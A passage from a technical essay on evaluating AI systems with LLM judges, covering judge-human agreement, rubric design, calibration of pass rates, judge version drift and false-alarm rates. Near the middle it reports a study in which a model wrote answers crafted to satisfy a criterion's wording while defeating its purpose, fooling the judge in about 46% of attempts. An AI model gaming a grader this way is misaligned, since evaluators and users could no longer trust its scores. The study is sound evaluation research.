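| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On the first two properties, the judges agree with each other about as much as people do, but their agreement with people is only 58% and 66% of the level between people. On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check, their agreement with people reaches 88% of that level. A study that reported only agreement between judges would make them look like good substitutes for human raters on the first two properties.

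Adding more judges helps only up to a point. If every judge has the same correlation r_JP with a person and every two judges have the same correlation r_JJ with each other, the average score of k judges has a correlation with that person of

r_panel = r_JP × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) r_JJ)).

For linguistic acceptability, this gives 0.30 for five judges and at most 0.35 for a panel of any size, because averaging reduces the errors judges make separately but not the errors they share. One additional person would do slightly better, at 0.357. For the other two properties, the ceilings are higher, at 0.40 and 0.57, and a large panel would beat one additional person.

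The formula also implies that making judges agree more can do harm. If r_JJ rises while r_JP stays the same, the panel's average correlates less well with people's ratings, because fewer of the judges' errors cancel out. This matters for the news summaries, because Han and Kim compared the experts' ratings with the average of all five judges. An increase in r_JJ from 0.58 to 0.65 lowers the panel's correlation by roughly 4% unless the single judges improve. Since the panel's agreement with experts hardly changed, each judge may have moved slightly closer to the experts without improving the average.

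A judge's measured agreement also depends on the kind of label. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman and colleagues found that 21 judges scored similarly on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences (kappa 0.376 to 0.511), but varied widely on JudgeBench, where the labels are objectively correct (0.271 to 0.875). Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge can therefore match people's preferences about as well as other judges do and still be much worse at recognising a correct answer.

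### Agreement that comes from sharing a rubric

Judges given the same rubric agree partly because they look for the same things. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, tried to measure how much of the agreement comes from the shared rubric. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese.

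The judges ranked the models almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between two judges' scores on single answers was only 0.72. The intraclass correlation, which also reflects differences in strictness, was 0.67. Rankings agreed more closely than scores because averaging over 100 answers removes many errors and the models were easy to tell apart. Models without instruction training averaged about 3 out of 10, and reasoning models about 6. Song and colleagues call the gap a paradox, but Thakur and colleagues had already found the same pattern with trivia questions.

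They then had each judge write its own rubric for every task and grade the answers of two strong models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1's answers | Qwen3-235B's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.224 | 0.254 |
| Five headings, such as content and style | 0.543 | 0.702 |
| A complete rubric written by Claude | 0.606 | 0.649 |

The figures are average correlations between judges, except in the last row, which covers only Gemini and GPT. Most of the gain came from the headings, although each judge still wrote its own criteria under them. Song and colleagues conclude that the structure of a rubric accounts for about 62% of agreement between judges. That percentage appears to be the rise from 0.24 to 0.62, averaged over the two models, divided by 0.62.

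The experiment shows that agreement between judges depends heavily on what the prompt tells them to grade. High agreement under one tailored prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt names the right qualities. This does not mean that 62% of the agreement is worthless. If one teacher marks essays for spelling and another for argument, telling both to mark argument will bring their marks closer for a good reason.

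### Rubrics with expert knowledge

Each judge in this experiment wrote and applied its rubric in four stages. It first recalled what an expert would know about the task, such as the conventions of a genre, and then listed biases that might affect its grading, such as a preference for confident prose. Next, it wrote five task-specific criteria and scored the answer on each one with evidence from the text. For a Gothic horror story, the original rubric had criteria such as "suspense" and "grammar", while the new one included "atmospheric dread construction".

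These rubrics lowered the average correlation between judges from 0.643 to 0.426 on DeepSeek-R1's answers and from 0.667 to 0.529 on Qwen3-235B's. But agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, which have established professional standards, and fell by 0.06 in literature. These results are hard to reconcile, because the overall drop is much larger than the one in literature, and finance and politics were reportedly between the two extremes.

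Song and colleagues infer that the original agreement rested largely on surface features such as formatting and tone. They argue that if the new rubrics had only added noise, agreement would have fallen in every field. But judges that write their own rubrics will probably write similar ones where a profession has settled standards and different ones where it has none, which would explain the pattern equally well. Without human grades, the experiment can't show which set of scores was better.

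One case shows that lower agreement can be an improvement. The answer being graded was a pitch for a Chinese company that tutored schoolchildren for profit, a business that a 2021 policy had banned. With the original rubric, Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. After the judges recalled background knowledge about the field, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 because of the policy and contradictions in the financial figures, and GPT gave 3.7. Gemini stayed at 9.9 and argued that the pitch turned the policy into an advantage. The judges now disagreed widely, but two of them had found a fault that matters more than presentation.

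### Verdicts predicted without the answer

A rubric might also influence verdicts independently of the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B check answers from four models against HealthBench's criteria for single conversations. They then trained a small classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50. It also predicted verdicts better than chance on *ResearchRubrics*.

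A classifier can predict a judge's verdicts from the wording of the criteria even if the judge reads every answer carefully, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard criteria, and answers meet 85% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. A classifier that recognises hard criteria from their wording would predict a perfect judge's verdicts with 85% accuracy. Teachers can likewise predict which exam questions most pupils will get wrong, even when the marking is accurate.

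Bagaria and colleagues recognised this problem and ran two tests in which the verdict should change. In the first, another model wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge told the two apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the remaining 44%.

In the second test, a model reversed the criterion while the answer stayed the same. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. The test itself may partly explain these low figures. If "recommends seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that doesn't mention doctors rightly fails both. The judge found neither version satisfied in 82.4% of cases for the first model's answers, as would be expected from such pairs.

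The first test is better evidence of a real weakness, although a small model wrote the answers and the researchers checked them by hand. It used one judge with 7 billion parameters, which is far weaker than the judges most companies now use. Bagaria and colleagues say they have not shown that the wording of a criterion causes the verdict. If it does, judges with the same rubric may tend toward the same verdicts on the same criteria, and part of their agreement would come from the prompt.

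### Similar scores for different reasons

Even when a judge and people agree on a score, they may disagree about why the answer deserves it. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 grade how AI models behave in difficult conversations, such as when a user claims expertise to make the model drop a justified criticism. To check the judge, they had five people rate each of 50 conversations on the same 1-to-5 scale. Claude's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score and were within one point of it in 84% of conversations.

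The judge and the raters also marked which items on a list of good and bad behaviours they had seen. They agreed less on this task. Petrova and Burden measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's choices that the majority of raters also made with the share of the majority's choices that the judge also made. F1 was 0.69 for good behaviours and only 0.11 for bad ones.

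The value for bad behaviours is probably imprecise, because only eight of the 50 conversations were clear failures. People may also choose different items, so that no fault gets a majority. Still, the result matters to anyone who uses a judge's reasons as well as its scores. If a shop's judge marks down replies for their tone and the supervisor marks down the same replies for wrong refund information, both may give a 2. A developer who relied on the judge's reasons would make the assistant more polite and leave the refund information wrong. The judge would then give higher scores than the supervisor, even though their scores had matched in the original test.

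### Removing criteria instead of rewriting them

Two other methods did bring grades closer to human ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, used disagreement to decide which criteria to remove. For each criterion, they counted the answers on which all the judges gave the same verdict and calculated

q = (1 + unanimous answers) / (2 + all answers).

The method keeps only criteria with a q of at least 0.80. A criterion on which the judges are unanimous for nine of ten answers has a q of 0.83, so it is kept. If they are unanimous for only eight, q is 0.75 and the criterion is dropped. On a set of legal tasks, this selection raised the judges' agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743, without using any human labels to choose the criteria. The method needs at least three judges.

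Removing disputed criteria can raise the agreement rate without correcting any verdicts. Suppose judges match people on 90% of 60 clear criteria and 65% of 40 disputed ones, so overall agreement is 80%. If the shop drops the disputed criteria, agreement rises to 90%, although every remaining verdict is the same as before. The shop also stops checking whatever those 40 criteria covered, which may be what its customers care about most.

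Chen and colleagues don't state how many legal criteria they kept. They kept 46% and 42% on two sets of financial tasks, but a language model produced the labels there, so those results don't measure agreement with people. On the legal tasks, how much the judges agreed with each other on a criterion also correlated only weakly (0.127) with how much they agreed with people on it. The judges still gave passing verdicts more often than people did (56–63% compared with 47%).

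Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, used human preferences to choose the criteria. They took 1,000 pairs of answers with a known human favourite from each of four datasets and had a language model list qualities that distinguished the answers in each pair. They merged thousands of these qualities into a short list, then kept the criteria on which the favourite usually scored higher. Brevity, for instance, may distinguish the answers in many pairs, but it is a poor criterion if people prefer the shorter answer only half the time.

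On pairs not used in the selection, judges with the new rubrics picked the human favourite 68.6% of the time, up from 65.0% with criteria chosen mainly by how often they came up. Agreement between judges fell from an alpha of 0.531 to 0.499. Judges therefore agreed more with people but less with each other, roughly the reverse of what happened with the news summaries. The benefit depends on the judge, though, and Qwen3-32B did better with no rubric than with the new ones.

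| Study | Change to the rubric | Human labels used for the change | Agreement between judges | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Agreement Without Alignment*, news summaries | Rewrote disputed clauses | None | Alpha +0.069 | Tau −0.007 |
| Chen and colleagues, legal tasks | Removed disputed criteria | None | Basis for the selection | Kappa +0.139, on the remaining criteria |
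| Roy and colleagues, four preference datasets | Kept criteria that favoured the preferred answer | 1,000 pairs per dataset | Alpha −0.032 | +3.6 points |

Differences in method probably explain much of the difference in results. Chen and colleagues left the difficult criteria out of the comparison, while Han and Kim kept them and graded the same texts before and after. Roy and colleagues could use human preferences to see which criteria pointed in the right direction, but the editor in Han and Kim's experiment had no such data. The datasets and measures also differ, so there may be other causes.

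When several judges agree on a criterion that nobody has edited to produce agreement, their agreement is some evidence that the criterion is clear. It is much weaker evidence if someone edited the criterion until the judges agreed, because the edit would have raised agreement even if it gave the criterion the wrong meaning.

Roy and colleagues found that a rubric can also fail in a way that neither agreement between judges nor agreement with people reveals. They had a model write answers that would score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and these answers fooled the judge in 46.4% of attempts. Adding rules against these tricks lowered the rate to 36.0% but hardly changed agreement between judges or accuracy on human preferences. Both rates are approximate because a second model decided which answers were exploits, and people confirmed about 73% of those it reported.

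A shop with a small budget for human grading could run three judges on a few hundred replies and have its supervisor grade the ones on which they disagree before anyone rewrites a criterion. The supervisor should also grade some replies on which the judges agree, because mistakes shared by all three appear only there. If the supervisor finds no mistakes in a random sample of 60 such replies, the error rate among all the replies on which the judges agree is probably below 5%.

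## Keeping scores comparable across deployments

A judge tailored to one deployment can agree well with the people there and still give scores that aren't comparable with those from another deployment. Suppose a shop and a bank each write a grading prompt for their support assistant, and both judges pass 70% of replies. The two assistants may still differ in quality, because each prompt can set its own threshold for a pass.

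The word "calibration" covers this problem and two others:

- Confidence calibration means that a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct.
- Human-scale calibration means that the judge's scores match those of human raters, so that its 4 stands for what a person would call a 4.
- Cross-prompt calibration means that the same score stands for the same quality under different prompts.

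AI judges can agree with their supervisors without producing scores that are comparable across deployments. If a bank's supervisor fails every reply with a cold tone and a shop's supervisor passes them, each judge could match its own supervisor perfectly, but a pass would still mean different things at the bank and the shop.

### Two judges that both pass 70%

Even when both supervisors apply the same standard, equal pass rates can hide a large difference. The calculation needs two figures for each judge: its sensitivity, which in medical testing and here means the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad replies that it fails. If θ is the true share of good replies, the judge's pass rate is

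observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. With invented error rates for the shop and the bank, it gives:

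| | Shop | Bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| True rate | 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 62% | 0.65 / 0.75 ≈ 87% |
| Good replies passed, per 1,000 replies | 585 | 693 |
| Bad replies passed, per 1,000 replies | 115 | 7 |
| Agreement with the human verdict | 85% | 82% |

The bank's assistant is 25 points better, but the pass rates don't reflect this. Testing each judge only in its own deployment wouldn't reveal the problem either, since each agrees with people on more than 80% of replies. The shop's judge errs by passing bad replies and the bank's by failing good ones, and either judge might be a sensible choice for the organisation that made it.

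### The number of human labels

Both error rates have to come from replies that a person has also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate among n replies, q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled replies that the human passed and failed.

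If a supervisor labels 200 randomly chosen replies in each of the two deployments, and the judges grade a very large number, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That is small enough to distinguish 62% from 87%. A margin of 3 points would require about 1,100 labels per deployment. Lee and colleagues give an example in which some 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the true rate in that example works out to zero, so the interval has no lower half.

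The same 200 labels could also estimate the true rate without a judge. The share that the supervisor passed would have a margin of just under 7 points for the shop and under 5 for the bank, so the correction doesn't improve a single measurement. It helps when the labels are reused for months, because the formula still works if the true rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't. In a similar comparison using votes from Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

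### When the correction fails

If sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, the judge passes good and bad replies at nearly the same rate. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies small errors in the estimates. It can also return an impossible result, such as a corrected rate of −8% if the shop's judge passed only 25% of replies.

Labels for one model's answers can also mislead a team that uses them for another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers,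 with a sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference close to zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it. This method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model and making weaker claims when these rates differ between models.

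Tailored prompts make this problem worse. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled replies, because the judge and prompt stay the same. The shop and the bank have different prompts, so neither can use the other's labels. Their supervisors also have to agree on what a good reply is, because the correction only estimates the share of replies each supervisor would pass.

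### A locked rubric and a human scale

Human-scale calibration can be part of the grading procedure itself. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, propose a system called RULERS, which works in three steps:

1. A language model turns a human rubric into a checklist of about 20 items, with rules for what counts as evidence. The software stores the checklist with a digital fingerprint and uses it unchanged for every text in the task.
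2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes passages in support. A program checks that the quotations occur in the text, then converts the marks into a score for each trait. If five items on organisation get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the text has 6 of 10 possible points, which is a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.
3. A regression model, fitted to texts with human scores, combines the trait scores into one value. The system then matches positions. A text whose value exceeds that of 80% of the human-scored texts gets the score found at that position in the human ranking.

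The last step would help almost any judge, so Hong and colleagues also applied it to a judge that only read the rubric and gave a score. The table shows the agreement between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. Calibration used 200 human-scored texts.

| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
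| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Sentences generated from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Calibration alone accounts for between a third and just over half of the improvement. On summaries, calibrated direct scoring is the better choice when human scores are scarce. With 100 human scores, it reached 0.374 and RULERS reached 0.339. RULERS used more than three times as many tokens per school essay as direct scoring.

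The quotations make a grade easier to check, but they don't prove it right. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading law exams, Nagl (2026) points out that a quotation shows that a passage exists, not that it meets the criterion.

RULERS also leaves the shop and the bank with separate scales. Each would need its own checklist and human scores, and a 4 would mean whatever the local raters mean by it. Scores from the two are comparable only if both sets of raters applied the same standard.

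### One scale from shared criteria

Search engines have a similar problem, because a judge can make fine distinctions among documents for one query without giving scores that are comparable across queries. The top-ranked document for one query may answer it fully, while the top-ranked document for another barely touches the topic. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses shared criteria to score documents for all queries on one scale. The work was done at Cohere, which sells search models.

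1. For each query, the judge compares ten documents at a time. A statistical model turns the comparisons into a tournament score t for every document, which has meaning only relative to other documents for that query.
2. The judge answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, from easy to hard. They ask whether it is on topic, contains useful information, discusses the particular thing named in the query, answers the question directly, and treats the topic in depth.
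3. Item response theory, which Choi and colleagues used to compare versions of a prompt, connects the two:

P(document meets criterion c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(τt + α − β)))

The difficulty β and sharpness γ of a criterion are the same for all queries, but each query has its own τ and α, which stretch and shift its tournament scores t to give calibrated scores τt + α. Suppose the top documents for two queries both have a tournament score of 2, but only one of them usually passes the question about a direct answer. The other document's query then gets a lower α, so that document gets a lower calibrated score.

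To test the result, 46 people graded 2,268 documents without seeing any scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The order of documents within a query stays the same by design, so the whole gain comes from better comparisons between queries.

The method also produces probabilities, so it can be used to test confidence calibration. The average gap between the predicted chance of meeting a criterion and the share of documents the judge said met it fell from 0.371 to 0.017. The gap between the final relevance probabilities and human grades was 0.054, so a model can predict a judge's answers closely and still predict people's grades somewhat less well.

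The human graders' questions were designed to resemble the judge's criteria, which probably raised their agreement with the judge. The choice of criteria otherwise mattered little. Of fifteen other rubrics, only those that ignored the query or put all the criteria at one end of the difficulty range reversed any clear differences between search models.

Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a shared rubric could link judgments from different prompts in the same way, but they did not test this. In their experiment, the same judge answered five identically worded questions throughout. If the shop and the bank embed a shared question in prompts full of local instructions, the judge may interpret it differently in each, and the question would no longer link the scores. Another possible link, based on the model Choi and colleagues used, is to grade the same texts under both prompts and estimate a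 separate threshold for each prompt.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Even with the same judge and prompt, a flag can be less reliable in one deployment than in another, because most flags are false alarms when bad replies are rare enough.

MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools, ran into this problem with its own judges. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that its judges failed 140,000 replies in 2.5 million gradings over six months, and that a second judge did not confirm 94% of these failures. Each judge looks for one fault, such as flattery or a mathematical error, and a flag sends the reply to an analyst. The team made three changes to 21 of the judges:

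- Repeated runs: a reply now fails only if the same judge fails it in every run, with up to five runs per reply. The software stops at the first pass, so most replies still need only one.
- A model for each judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on structure and mathematics.
- Softer rubrics: many now require a fault to be unambiguous or to dominate the reply. The flattery judge used to fail a reply for three phrases of excessive praise close together. It now needs at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

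On 2,482 invented requests, the old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. The new judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct, a precision of 48.9%. An analyst now reads about two flags, instead of 167, to find a real fault.

The team did not measure the changes separately, but its records suggest that most of the improvement came from the rubric edits rather than from repetition. In an early trial with three judges, increasing the number of runs from one to three reduced flags by only about 40%. Many of the flags must therefore have appeared in every run.

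The size of the improvement is uncertain. People checked all the new flags, but fixed rules helped to sort the old ones into right and wrong, and a rule may have dismissed some real faults. The team also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases that it used for the final figures. Nobody checked the replies that no judge had flagged, so the number of missed failures is unknown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the replies in this set and judged them for 12 of the 21 faults, which could have hidden mistakes that the model doesn't detect.

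Real failures were too rare in sampled traffic to show whether the softer judges still caught them, so the team wrote a second set of 570 replies, each with an obvious fault. The new judges caught every fault. The set prevented at least one bad decision, because the team rejected a softer student-safety rubric after it passed a reply that ignored a pupil's distress. But the set contains no moderate or disputed failures, and the old judges had already caught nearly all of its faults. Some types of fault appear in only 12 replies, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate of 74%.

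The softer rubrics also changed what counts as a fail. A reply with four phrases of empty praise might have failed before but passes now, so the old and new failure rates don't measure the same thing. Rohlfs and colleagues had good reason to accept this, because they wanted to find faults worth fixing.

### Criteria that change during grading

People also revise their standards without planning to. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift" after watching users build automatic checks for model outputs. The users needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade some before they knew what their criteria were. One user gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. This keeps the labels uniform but gives the judge a standard the user no longer holds.

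Later work found the same pattern. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), which describes a tool for writing grading criteria, users had to see outputs before they could define what they wanted. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both experts and lay users revised their criteria, and raised the possibility that they were fitting them to the particular outputs they had seen. If a shop's supervisor reads ten long-winded replies and adds a rule on brevity, the rule may reflect those ten replies more than what customers care about. Testing the revised criteria on new replies would help show whether this has happened.

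Even a good revision to the rubric makes earlier grades out of date, including the human labels behind the correction formula. Nagl derives a strict rule from German examination law, which requires examiners to apply the same standards to every script for a task. Under this rule, each task gets one versioned rubric and one fixed version of the judge, and any correction to the rubric applies to all the scripts. A shop could follow the same rule by regrading a sample of old replies after each revision.

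### A new judge under an old prompt

A judge's standard can change even when its prompt stays the same. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The team had to spend time confirming that its products had not gotten worse.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 AI judges on 977 Portuguese practice essays, which people had scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest judge's average score was 219 points below the most lenient judge's. All five changes of model version shifted the average, by up to 133 points. A school that switched judges between two year groups could mistake such a shift for a decline in writing.

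Between 30 and 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that adjusting a judge's scores can remove. In a simulated comparison of year groups, the adjustment reduced a false decline of 133 points to 0.1. It corrects a judge's general strictness but not its disagreements with people about particular essays, and it may not carry over to another prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the judges' ranking by strictness stayed much the same in Portuguese (a Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed considerably in a similar test with English essays (0.56).

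A change in the average is also only one of the things that can go wrong. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models grade the same research proposals, and distinguish three kinds of change:

| What changes | Sign | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General strictness | All scores move by a similar amount | Adjust the scores |
| Order | Answers trade places | Grade the old answers again |
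| Resolution | Most answers get the same score | Don't use the new judge for this task |

Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly made the judge more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. With Mistral Small 3.2, 93% of the proposals got the same score, and 59% of the top 30% differed from the previous version's. The new model still listed each proposal's faults correctly, so someone reading its explanations might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly fixed it, and the problem did not occur on code reviews. A judge that works in one deployment can therefore fail in another for reasons that have little to do with its general ability.

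Newer versions of a judge model aren't reliably stricter or better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Yang, Hou and Yang compared neighbouring models in two series and found only one clear gain, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next.

Regrading a fixed set of old replies shows whether a shift in scores comes from the judge or the product. The replies can't have changed, so if their scores move by more than the usual variation between runs, the judge has changed. Exam boards similarly slip scripts with known scores into a marker's pile. In Sunkavalli's test, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. The replies should resemble ordinary ones. For example, Gemma 4 looked clearly stricter than Gemma 3 on a set that included specially chosen clean and flawed proposals, but the difference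 on the wider pool was small enough to be chance.

The same check detects a hidden change to the prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on telling the two causes apart, simulates such a change by instructing the judge to choose the lower score whenever it is undecided between two.

### A common core with local additions

An organisation with several deployments can let each team write its whole grading prompt, or set a few core criteria for everyone and let teams add their own. For the shop and the bank, the core criteria might be that a reply states no false policy, tells the customer what to do next and stays polite. The shop could add a criterion about return labels, and the bank could add one about identity checks.

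| Purpose | Full customisation | Common core with local additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring one product | Works while prompt and judge stay the same, but a revision interrupts the series | The core scores continue when local criteria change |
| Comparing models on the same requests | Works if every model faces the same criteria for each request | Adds little |
| Comparing deployments | Needs human labels to one standard in each deployment | Possible for the core criteria, with human labels as a check |

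When a team monitors its own deployment, the criteria specific to that deployment usually matter most because they cover faults the team can fix. A fully customised prompt does no harm for this purpose, as long as the team freezes it between revisions and regrades old replies after each revision. Including a core of shared criteria is a safeguard for teams that revise their prompts often.

Models competing for the same job can be compared using scenario-specific criteria, as long as the conditions are identical for every model. HealthBench has separate criteria for each conversation and can still compare models because they all answer the same conversations. Even under identical conditions, one judge with one prompt can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's, as the biology example shows. A close result therefore needs human labels for both models.

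A common core of criteria is most useful for comparing the shop with the bank, but only if the judge scores the core in a separate call. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, judges became more lenient about most rules when the prompt contained many others. If the bank added fifteen local rules to the same prompt, its politeness score could rise without any change in its replies. The wording, scale and judge version also have to match across deployments, since each can shift the scores. Separate calls cost more, but the extra cost is small if the core has only three criteria.

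None of these studies tested the two designs against each other, and a shared core also has drawbacks. To apply a criterion such as "States no false policy", the judge needs each organisation's policies in its prompt, so part of the prompt still has to differ. Criteria broad enough for both deployments may also miss what matters most in either. To check the core, one group of people could grade 200 replies from each deployment by the same written standard. Comparing the judges' grades with theirs would give each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Even on a perfectly matched scale, scores still depend on how hard the requests are. If the bank's customers mostly ask for opening hours and the shop's mostly dispute refunds, the bank's assistant may score higher without being better.
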